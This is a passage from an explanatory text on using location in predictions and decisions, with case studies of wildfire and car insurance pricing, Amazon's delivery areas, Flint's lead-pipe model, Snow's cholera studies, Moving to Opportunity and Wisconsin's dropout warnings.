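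The MortgagePoint also cites a University of California, Berkeley, analysis of five recent California fires, which found that such measures can halve the risk to homes. That result comes from real fires, but it may be confounded if, for example, protected homes are also newer or farther apart.

### Why an insurer can price by location

A home insurer that only wants to set a price needs to predict its losses well, whatever causes them, like a health insurer using the pneumonia model. Suppose it covers 1,000 homes in one valley, each worth $500,000. Half are protected and have a 0.5% chance of burning in a year, while the rest have a 1% chance. Expected claims are $3.75 million a year, so a flat premium of $3,750 per home would cover them, ignoring expenses. The insurer can charge by location without inspecting any roofs.

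An insurer can also use location to estimate how many of the homes it insures could burn together. If each of the 1,000 homes had an independent 1% chance of burning each year, about ten would burn in a typical year. If instead a single fire destroyed all of them once a century, the average would be the same, but the insurer would owe $500 million at once. An insurer therefore has good reason to limit how many homes it covers in one valley, even if every house there is well protected.

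The flat price works badly if the aim is fewer fires. An owner who protects a house in the valley cuts expected claims by $2,500 a year, but the premium stays the same, so the insurer keeps the saving. If the work costs $10,000, the owner would recover the money in four years under a premium that reflected the house's risk. In principle, a competitor could inspect homes, offer the protected ones a lower premium and leave the first insurer with the worst risks. This will not happen if inspections cost too much or few companies want to sell policies in the valley.

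When an insurer drops a house, the owner loses even the chance of a discount. In 2025, insurers did not renew about 4.5% of homeowners' policies in Utah, the highest rate in the country, and California had the second-highest rate (Woodhouse, 2026, *In 2025, Utah had US' highest home insurance nonrenewal rate*). The insurer avoids the loss, but the house is as likely to burn as before. In California, the owner may have to turn to the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, which licensed home insurers run. It offers more limited policies at a higher cost.

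### Rules in California and Colorado

California's wildfire pricing rule, which took effect on 14 October 2022, requires insurers that vary their prices by wildfire risk to give a separate discount for each protective measure on a mandatory list. The California Department of Insurance's *FAQ* (2025) explains that the rule also covers pricing by territory if the territories differ in wildfire risk, even if the insurer never mentions fire. Insurers must tell owners how many dollars each missing measure would save them, and owners can appeal their wildfire risk scores.

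The minimum discount is $1 per measure. The rule also requires credit for some community efforts, and the state's 2024 list of communities that follow good fire-planning practice appears to include all of Los Angeles County. The department confirms that any property in the county should therefore qualify for some discount. This credit again depends on the address, since an owner gets it without doing anything to the house.

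Scott and Alvarado (2023), writing for insurance companies, warn that the rule is hard to comply with and may push rates below an adequate level. If a discount is larger than the reduction in losses, the insurer has to charge other customers more or lose money. Some companies have nevertheless included the discounts in their plans. Farmers Insurance (2026) announced a plan that took effect on 15 September 2026, with discounts for measures against wildfire and an average rate increase of 1.5%.

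The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1182* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires insurers to account for owners' measures to reduce risk, and for community work such as thinning forests, in their models or their pricing. If the models leave these out, insurers must give discounts to owners who can prove the work was done. Insurers must also tell each owner the property's risk score, where it falls in the possible range, which features of the property contributed most to it and what effect each measure could have. They must give their models to the state insurance commissioner, but the law treats the models as trade secrets, so outside researchers cannot use the public records law to check them. According to the law firm Hall Evans, the commissioner, Michael Conway, had doubted that the model most insurers used gave accurate scores.

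Two regulations supplement the law. Since 1 October 2026, insurers have had to publish the measures that earn a discount or state that they offer none (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). From 1 January 2027, they must justify their wildfire models with documents and actuarial evidence when they file their rates (Sugrim, 2026). Sugrim also describes an emergency order after the Aspen Acres Fire that barred insurers from canceling or not renewing policies in the affected area for 60 days. The order is based entirely on location, which suits its purpose of keeping everyone near the fire insured temporarily.

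Neither California's pricing rule nor Colorado's law requires insurers to sell anyone a policy. SB 1076, a California bill from February 2026, would require insurers, starting in 2028, to cover any home that meets the state's fire-safety standards. Its sponsor, Senator Sasha Renée Pérez, said survivors of the Eaton fire feared that insurers would refuse them even after they rebuilt to the highest standard. The Los Angeles Times article *State bill would mandate insurance for homeowners who reduce wildfire risks* (2026) reports that insurers warned the mandate could drive companies out of the state. As introduced, the bill let insurers with too much risk concentrated in one area seek a temporary waiver.

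California's policy was still changing in late 2026. At the end of September, Balber (2026), in *Law Signed to Give California Consumers New Paths to Keep Home Insurance*, welcomed a new state law on behalf of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Jane Kim won the November election for insurance commissioner and planned to review the reforms of her predecessor, Ricardo Lara, who had introduced the pricing rule (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). She has also proposed state-run wildfire insurance (Ding, 2026, *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*). If the state took over this risk, its prices would determine whether protecting a house saved the owner money.

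### Car insurance by ZIP code

Car insurers use a driver's address partly to predict accidents, which are more common on some streets than on others. An address also gives some information about who lives there. In 2015, the Consumer Federation of America found that premiums in predominantly African-American neighborhoods were on average 70% higher than elsewhere. An industry association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk". The 70% gap does not disprove this, because accidents might have cost more in those neighborhoods.

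In 2017, the news organization ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports tested the industry's claim by comparing premiums for safe drivers with the amounts insurers paid out in each ZIP code. They covered California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states whose regulators had the data. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes the method.

ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* reports that some major insurers charged as much as 30% more in minority neighborhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 companies charged at least 10% more. Atlanta Black Star reported that in the other three states studied, about half of the insurers charged more in risky minority areas than in equally risky white ones.

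An industry group called the findings flawed, according to the Associated Press (2017). Some caution is reasonable, because payouts for a whole ZIP code may differ from what one company's own customers there cost it, so a gap at a single insurer could arise without unfair pricing. This explanation is less convincing when 33 of 34 companies show a gap, unless the payout figures omit some expense that is higher in all the minority neighborhoods. If the finding is right, the prices fail the industry's own standard, because the address raises the premium without predicting a matching increase in losses.

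California had already restricted the use of addresses. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, car insurance rates must depend mainly on driving record, experience and miles driven. The number and severity of accidents near a driver's home can count only as secondary factors. According to Consumer Watchdog, the investigation still found gaps in California, including one of 32% at Liberty Mutual in some ZIP codes.

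Colorado's rules on how life insurers manage algorithms and outside consumer data now also cover car insurers, which had to comply by 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

### Amazon's delivery areas

In April 2016, Bloomberg mapped where Amazon Prime members could get free same-day delivery. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to a passage quoted by the Eticas Foundation. In Boston, the service left out Roxbury, where about 59% of the residents were Black, but covered the ZIP codes on every side of it. Fortune (2016) reported that Amazon called Roxbury an "anomaly".

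Amazon said it had first chosen ZIP codes with many Prime members and had not considered the ethnic makeup of those areas. Bloomberg found no evidence that the company used race, according to GeekWire. Distance to a warehouse also affected which areas Amazon served, but it doesn't explain Roxbury's exclusion well, since drivers served the neighborhoods all around it.

Counting existing Prime members is a sensible way to find demand for a new service, but it can create a feedback loop, because people have less reason to join where Prime offers less. Membership is also an imperfect measure of how useful delivery would be. According to Fortune, community leaders said many people in the excluded areas had no car and few grocery stores nearby.

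Amazon soon agreed to serve Roxbury. In May, it promised to extend same-day delivery to every ZIP code in the 27 cities where it offered the service, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016).

### Why deleting race does not remove it

A program that never receives anyone's race can still treat racial groups differently, because people of different races tend to live in different places. If a service depends only on the ZIP code, the share of a group that gets it is

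P(served | group) = Σ P(served | ZIP) × P(ZIP | group), summed over all ZIP codes.

Deleting race from the program's inputs affects only the first factor, the rule for choosing ZIP codes. No change to the inputs alters the second factor, which is where the members of each group live.

Suppose a city has two ZIP codes, East and West, with 10,000 people each. In East, 80% of residents are Black and 10% are Prime members. In West, 10% are Black and 20% are members. A company serves any ZIP code where more than 15% of residents are members, so it serves only West. Its service area then includes 1,000 of the city's 9,000 Black residents (11%) and 9,000 of its 11,000 other residents (82%). The company doesn't serve the 1,000 members in East, although it knows who they are.

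Deleting the ZIP code as well may not help, because other inputs that depend on the neighborhood, such as a home's price or its distance from a warehouse, can carry the same information. The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery* argues that Amazon should have asked why its customer data looked as it did, since the demographics behind such data are not racially neutral.

Deleting race from the data also makes the problem harder to detect. Bloomberg and ProPublica could find the gaps only by comparing delivery areas and premiums with the racial makeup of each neighborhood. A company can keep this data to check its results without giving it to the program that makes the decisions.

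Amazon's eventual solution changed the first factor in the formula. Once every ZIP code in a city has the service, P(served | ZIP) is 1 everywhere, so the total for each group is also 1. An insurer that charged everyone the same would have to give up pricing by risk, but it can check whether the extra charge for an address matches extra losses there.

### Lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River without the treatment needed to control corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the tap water. The city then had to replace the lead and galvanized steel service lines, which connect homes to the water mains, but it did not know where they were. Its records included more than 100,000 handwritten index cards. Of 1,489 homes that the records listed as having copper lines, about a quarter had lines that were not entirely copper, according to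 figures in *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018).

Abernethy and colleagues built a model that estimated the probability that each home had a hazardous line. It combined the city's records with water tests, earlier inspections and details of 55,893 properties. A second layer corrected for location, relying mostly on local results in voting precincts with many known pipes and moving the estimate toward the city-wide pattern in those with few. Among homes not used to fit the model, one with a hazardous line scored higher than one with a safe line about 94% of the time.

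The best predictors of a hazardous line were a home's age, value and location. Abernethy and colleagues make no causal claim about them, and the program did not need one. A low house price does not cause a line to contain lead, but crews only needed to know where to dig, because they would replace the line itself if it was hazardous.

The early data were skewed, like police records that depend on where officers patrol, because crews had dug where they expected lead. In the first large group of homes, they found it in the public part of 96% of the lines. A report in late 2016 estimated that the city needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements, which proved too high. The researchers therefore persuaded the city to check homes elsewhere, some of them chosen at random, with a hydrovac, a truck that uses water jets and suction to dig a small hole. A check could cost as little as $250, compared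 with $2,500 for a full excavation that found only copper. The researchers also sent the hydrovac to homes where the model's predictions were uncertain, because those results were the most useful for training it.

By the end of 2017, the program had checked 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228. The city then hired the engineering firm AECOM, which did not use the model. Figures for both periods come from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), which reprints a report from The Atlantic.

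| Period and area | Homes checked | Lines to replace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program through 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| Whole city, 2018 to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 96% |
| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 4% |

Mayor Karen Weaver had asked AECOM to work in every ward. The project manager said the city did not want to explain to a council member why there was no work in their district. AECOM divided the city into ten zones and initially assigned 600 addresses in each. In mid-2018, crews found lead in some lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes, so Weaver ordered full excavations. She also wanted crews to dig at every house on the selected blocks, because residents complained when workers dug at a neighbor's house and skipped theirs.

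Part of the fall from 70% to 15% was to be expected, because the earlier crews had concentrated on the areas with the most lead and the city had fewer hazardous lines than people had thought. But there was still lead to find in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted that crews would find it in 80% of digs. They found it in 96%, yet they dug there less than in any other ward. They dug most in the two wards where the model predicted the least lead.

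The 2017 results were not all due to the model either. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that it had less influence on which lines crews replaced than on which homes they inspected, because replacement decisions were more political. Up to September 2017, 81.2% of replacement visits found a hazardous line. This is higher than the 70% in the table, probably because it excludes exploratory inspections. In a simulation on the same homes, following the researchers' method raised the rate to 98% and cut the cost of each successful replacement by about 11%.

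A low success rate is expensive. If a share h of full excavations finds a hazardous line, and Flint pays $5,000 for a replacement and $2,500 for an unnecessary dig, the cost per line replaced is

$5,000 + $2,500 × (1 − h) / h.

This comes to about $6,000 when h is 70% and $19,000 when h is 15%. The real difference was smaller because hydrovac checks in both periods cost far less than full excavations.

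One benefit of digging everywhere was that thousands of families learned for certain that their pipes were copper. The project manager doubted that residents would have trusted a computer model's prediction. But even if the city was going to dig at every home eventually, it could have used the model to start with the homes most likely to have lead. In a court filing, one of the researchers, Eric Schwartz, estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines.

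The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was suing the city, argued that Flint had stopped prioritizing lead removal. The state, which was reimbursing the contractors, said it would suspend payments. By February 2019, the city had apparently returned to the model, according to Water Online (2019), and a resident complained at a council meeting that it should have been using the model all along.

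By May 2025, Flint had replaced 10,529 lead or galvanized lines with federal money, according to the EPA (2025). Crews had replaced about 7,800 by mid-December 2018, so at least 2,700 homes waited until after that date for a safe line.

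## When a location is a sound basis for action, and how to check

Like the crews looking for lead pipes in Flint, many decision-makers need nothing more from a location than a good prediction.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) use two toy examples to show when a decision requires knowing a cause and when a forecast is enough. A policymaker considering paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Another, who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, needs only a forecast, because the umbrella won't affect the weather.

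They write π for the payoff, X₀ for the action and Y for the outcome, such as the amount of rain. The effect of a little more of the action on the payoff has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's direct value, given how much rain falls. An umbrella is worth a lot in a downpour and nothing in sunshine, so estimating this term requires predicting Y. The second term multiplies how much the rain matters by how much the action changes the rain, so estimating it requires knowing the action's causal effect. This term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't change the rain. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its first term is zero. The same is true of STORMY's pyramid of trailers, which saves lives only by moving tornadoes.

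The formula assumes the payoff function is known. Everyone knows that an umbrella keeps rain off, but that is causal knowledge, and for many actions nobody has it. The answer also depends on which outcome Y stands for. If Y is a tornado, handing out weather radios is an umbrella problem, because the radios don't affect the tornado. If Y is a death, the radios are meant to prevent it, and the town needs to know how much they reduce the risk. Ranking people by baseline risk leaves out that effect and treats the second case as an umbrella problem too.

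A forecast used to decide whether to carry an umbrella can draw on causal knowledge. Weather forecasters use models of how the atmosphere works, and these models make their forecasts better.

Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement, which about 500,000 patients a year receive through Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is worthwhile only for patients who live long enough to enjoy the new joint. The researchers used 3,305 variables from insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, and including them would have brought back the causation term.

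On average, 4.2% of patients died in that period. The article gives two death rates for the riskiest 1%, 56% in the text and 43.5% in the results table. The lower figure fits better with the article's statement that this group had a tenth of futile operations. In a simulation, the researchers reassigned the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients with lower risk. This avoided 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, but it postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived. Nearly four fifths of the postponed operations would therefore have been worthwhile by the researchers' standard.

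The swap also assumes that high-risk patients gain no more from a new joint than others do. Kleinberg and colleagues found that earlier visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections varied little with predicted risk. That is reassuring, but these measures indicate how much patients needed the operation rather than how much it helped them.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate that prediction tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education can produce large benefits and pay for themselves. They conclude that governments should fund more development and careful evaluation of these tools, but not necessarily expand their use. Liu and colleagues, who are more doubtful, argue that introducing a prediction changes how an organization makes decisions, so one should judge it as an intervention even if the original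 task looked like pure forecasting.

### Why tornado warnings can go by location

When forecasters issue a tornado warning, they name an area and tell everyone in it to take shelter. This is sound even if nothing about the area attracts tornadoes, because sheltering protects people without changing the storm. Radar signs are likewise useful to forecasters even if they are only symptoms of a tornado.

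False alarms don't make this unreasonable either. Suppose a home in a warned area has a 1 in 500 chance of being hit, and that if it is hit, having gone to a sturdy building lowers a resident's chance of dying from 10% to 1%. Each trip prevents an average of 0.09 / 500 = 0.00018 deaths, or one death for about 5,600 trips. Many people would accept half an hour's inconvenience for that reduction in risk.

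Sheltering also doesn't affect the forecast data, because tornadoes don't move when people go indoors. Police patrols in a hot spot may affect the data used to predict burglaries, since burglars may go elsewhere in response.

### Low ground and dirty water in London

Sometimes a location helps people find a cause they can remove. Two investigators of the cholera epidemics in nineteenth-century London drew different conclusions from much the same geography.

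William Farr ran the statistics at the General Register Office, which recorded England's deaths. As Eyler (2001) recounts in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, Farr found that deaths in the epidemic of 1848–49 fell steadily with height above the Thames. If C and C′ are the death rates in two districts with average elevations of e and e′ feet, then

C = C′ × (e′ + 12.8) / (e + 12.8).

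For example, if the rate at river level is 174 deaths per 10,000 people, the formula gives 174 × 12.8 / 112.8, or about 20, at 100 feet.

| Elevation in feet | Deaths per 10,000, by Farr's formula | Deaths per 10,000, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Farr thought that wet, filthy ground by the river gave off organic particles that people breathed in, and that the particles thinned out higher up. His formula passed a test on new data when William Duncan, Liverpool's medical officer, grouped his city's districts by elevation and reported that they followed the same law. But a formula can predict well in a second city if the same unmeasured cause varies with height there too.

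The physician John Snow believed that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the bodies of earlier victims, usually in water contaminated with sewage. He argued that low districts had more deaths because their water was dirtier. If Farr was right, families should move uphill or the city should clean up the riverbank, but if Snow was right, a water company could save lives by moving its intake.

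In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, Snow looked for places where elevation and water supply did not go together. Bethlehem Hospital and two prisons stood on very low ground surrounded by cholera, but they had deep wells and escaped it entirely or almost entirely. High towns such as Wolverhampton and Merthyr Tydfil had suffered badly. Brixton, 56 feet up, lost 55 people in 10,000, while many districts north of the river at less than half that height lost fewer than 19. Farr's formula gives about 32 for Brixton and at least 55 for those lower districts.

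London's water companies provided a better test. In 1849, the Lambeth Company and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company both drew dirty water from the Thames in London. In 1852, Lambeth moved its works upstream to Thames Ditton, above the city's sewage. In some districts both companies' pipes ran down the same streets, so neighboring houses often had different suppliers. When cholera returned in 1854, Snow traced which company supplied the houses where people had died. These are his figures for the first four weeks.

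| Company | Houses supplied | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 286 | 71 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 14 | 5 |

The death rate was 14 times as high in houses with the dirtier water. Over the first seven weeks the ratio was between eight and nine, perhaps because the disease was by then also spreading in other ways.

Eyler points out that Snow's table doesn't compare neighbors. Snow did not yet know how many houses each company supplied in the mixed districts, so he divided by all the houses it supplied anywhere. The two companies' whole territories differed in elevation, income and housing, and E. A. Parkes, a reviewer of the time, objected on these grounds.

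A comparison over time partly answers Parkes. In 1849, the parish of Christchurch had a slightly higher death rate than St. Saviour next door. By 1853, most of Christchurch had Lambeth's new supply, while St. Saviour still had only Southwark and Vauxhall water. That year 43 people per 100,000 died of cholera in Christchurch, compared with 227 in St. Saviour. Lasting differences in elevation or wealth can't easily explain why the gap opened after the water changed.

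When residents didn't know their water supplier, Snow tested the water for salt. Southwark and Vauxhall's water was much saltier than Lambeth's that summer, but he later learned that its saltiness varied greatly with the tides and the weather. Any resulting mistakes would mostly have weakened his evidence. Lambeth's water would not have turned salty, because the company drew it at Thames Ditton, which tidal water could not reach. But a less salty sample from Southwark and Vauxhall could have been mistaken for Lambeth's, adding to the deaths counted among Lambeth's customers.

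Farr helped Snow with unpublished death records, and by 1866 he agreed that cholera spread mainly through water. In that year's epidemic, deaths were concentrated among customers of the East London company, which had been illegally pumping from a contaminated reservoir. Farr still kept a version of his elevation law. It accurately described where people had died, and a relief committee in 1849 could have used it to decide where to send nurses.

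Modern prediction tools can also lead officials to a cause. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes a system that the University of Chicago and the city's health department built to predict which children were at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could deal with the lead before it harmed the children. The system doesn't have to identify why a child is at risk if the inspector can recognize lead and has the power to get it removed.

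### Moving to Opportunity

Children who grow up in poor neighborhoods earn less as adults, but the cause could be their families rather than the neighborhood. In the 1990s, the American housing department tested this with an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. It enrolled about 4,600 families from public housing in very poor parts of five cities and assigned them to three groups by lottery. One group received housing vouchers it could use only in areas where fewer than 10% of people were poor. Another received ordinary vouchers, and the third received no voucher through the experiment.

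Early results showed that parents' health had improved in some ways but their earnings had not, which disappointed people who had hoped they would earn more. In 2016, economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Children who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery, and whose families moved with the restricted voucher, earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the group without vouchers. Those who were already teenagers did not gain and may have lost a little.

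Only about half the families offered the restricted voucher used it, and those who did may have been more determined or better organized than the rest. The economists therefore compared everyone offered the voucher with everyone in the group without one, then divided the difference by the share who had moved. This gives the effect on families who moved, as long as the offer made no difference to those who stayed.

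The lottery gives good evidence about do(move), but not about what in the new neighborhoods helped, because schools, safety and neighbors all changed together. The pattern by age suggests that years spent in a better area matter, and that moving also does some harm, such as the loss of friends, which a teenager has less time to make up for. The experiment also moved a few thousand families into areas that otherwise stayed much as they were, so its results can't be used to predict what would happen if a city emptied a whole neighborhood.

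### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin introduced a system that predicts each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about students and their schools and labels each student as low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

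The high-risk label is supposed to lead to help such as tutoring or counseling, so it should make a student more likely to graduate. The system labels a student high risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin of error, is below 78.5%. To estimate whether the label had the intended effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below this cutoff, who are almost alike apart from the label. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

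Students just on the high-risk side of the cutoff were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the system may have had a useful effect or none. The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff, and it combines the effects of whatever help different schools gave.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available features and another only on features of schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Each model picked the 11% of students it considered most at risk. Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school and district model. Perdomo and colleagues call this gap slight, although the simpler model's list contained about 18% fewer students who failed to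 graduate on time. Both models did far better than picking at random in a state where 90% graduate.

They argue that the gap doesn't matter for targeting help. If help raises any student's chance of graduating by five points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group, because few students in either are already almost certain to graduate. This assumes that help works equally well for everyone in both groups. But the students picked by school and district had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond more to help. That would be consistent with the student-aid reminders, which worked best on people already close to filing.

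Choosing whole schools also allows help that nobody can give to one student, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this makes predictions for entire schools or districts "much more actionable". Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The main drawback is that a ranking of schools would pass over struggling students in successful districts.

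The accuracy of the school and district model does not prove that schools cause students to drop out. Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race, so a school's name also carries information about its students' families. Spending more on a school could help whether the cause is the school or the students' family circumstances, because the money reaches the students who are there. The predictions contain no evidence about the effect of closing the school and sending its students elsewhere. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their results to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

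### Six checks before acting on a place

Suppose a program finds that many people have died in tornadoes at one trailer park and recommends that the state buy the park and move everyone out. Officials can check the recommendation in six steps, beginning with the cheapest.

1. State which link the action changes. Moving the residents might put them in fewer tornadoes' paths or in stronger buildings, and if they take their trailers to the next town it will do neither. Liu and colleagues suggest a program logic diagram, which connects an organization's resources and activities to its final goals. This takes a meeting or two. It can miss side effects, and people can agree on a link that doesn't exist, as STORMY's programmers might have done. Kleinberg and colleagues used this step when they separated deaths that surgery might have caused from those that only made it futile.

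2. Draw the causal diagram, including how events get into the records. It needs the time of people who know the place, such as engineers, residents and forecasters. A forgotten arrow leaves no trace in the drawing, so it helps to ask people who disagree. The doctors in the pneumonia project supplied a missing arrow when they suggested that people with asthma seek care sooner.

3. Look for places with the feature but without the suspected cause, and for the reverse. In the tornado case, this means finding trailers with good anchors and houses with none. The two unanchored permanent houses near Beauregard are an example of the reverse. Snow found one too. A widow in Hampstead, an area otherwise free of cholera, died after drinking water brought to her from the Broad Street pump, which he blamed for a large outbreak elsewhere in London. Such searches mean fieldwork, and Snow went from door to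 door with sample bottles. They can also mislead, because exceptions are few and an investigator with a favorite theory may notice only the helpful ones. Eyler thinks Snow ignored evidence against his theory.

4. Adjust for the confounders in the records, then calculate how strong a hidden one would have to be. ProPublica took the first half of this step when it compared car insurance premiums only between ZIP codes with similar accident costs. The adjustment formula is cheap to apply once the data exist, but collecting the data may not be.

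   For the second half, suppose a hidden trait multiplies the risk of harm by g, and the feature itself does nothing. If p₁ is the share of places with the feature that have the trait, and p₀ is the share among the other places, the records will show a risk ratio of

   (1 + p₁ × (g − 1)) / (1 + p₀ × (g − 1)).

This ratio cannot exceed either g or p₁ / p₀. In the thousand invented counties, strikes were 2.5 times as common where there were many trailers. Storminess was four times as common there and multiplied the risk by six, so it could produce the whole ratio. Snow's ratio of 14 is much harder to explain by a hidden trait, which would have to be at least 14 times as common among Southwark and Vauxhall's houses as among Lambeth's. Poverty alone could not produce it if more than about 7% of Lambeth's houses were poor, because 14 times that share would exceed 100%. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues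 made the same argument in 1959 against the idea that a hidden trait, rather than smoking, explained smokers' lung cancer. The calculation takes an afternoon, but it doesn't detect reporting bias or rule out several weaker confounders that together produce the ratio.

5. Run a randomized pilot. If a lottery decides which parks get a shelter or which families get an offer to move, hidden confounders no longer matter, apart from chance differences between the groups. A pilot costs money and time, and some people have to wait for help. It also has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 70% to 75%, a study needs about 1,250 students in each group, and more if it assigns whole schools. The police experiment in Shreveport had only six districts.

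Liu and colleagues report that advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University. They also describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending a program for each job seeker based on estimated effects. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the pilot provided little evidence about whether the recommendations were good. Liu and colleagues stress that without software an agency would usually still follow some rule of its own, so a new system has to do better than that rule, not just better than doing nothing.

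6. Measure the final outcome. In a randomized trial of early warning systems at 73 schools in the Midwest, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) credits the same trial with reducing course failure too. Neither result shows whether more students graduated. The Wisconsin study did measure graduation, but it had to wait years for eighth-graders to finish high school.

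Some final outcomes are too rare for a pilot to measure. An Alabama mobile home has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being hit in a year. If someone dies in one of every 20 homes hit, a group of 10,000 unanchored homes would take about 60 years to record ten deaths. Officials would have to measure each link in the causal chain separately, for example by checking after each storm whether the new anchors held. That can miss a failure elsewhere in the chain, such as a wall that collapses on a family even though the home's anchors held.

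Liu and colleagues' paper is a research proposal, and no one is required to follow it. Existing rules tend to test only the forecast. For example, the actuarial evidence that Colorado will require for wildfire models can show that a risk score matches past losses, but a fire department choosing between clearing brush and replacing vents would still have to find out how many houses each would save.
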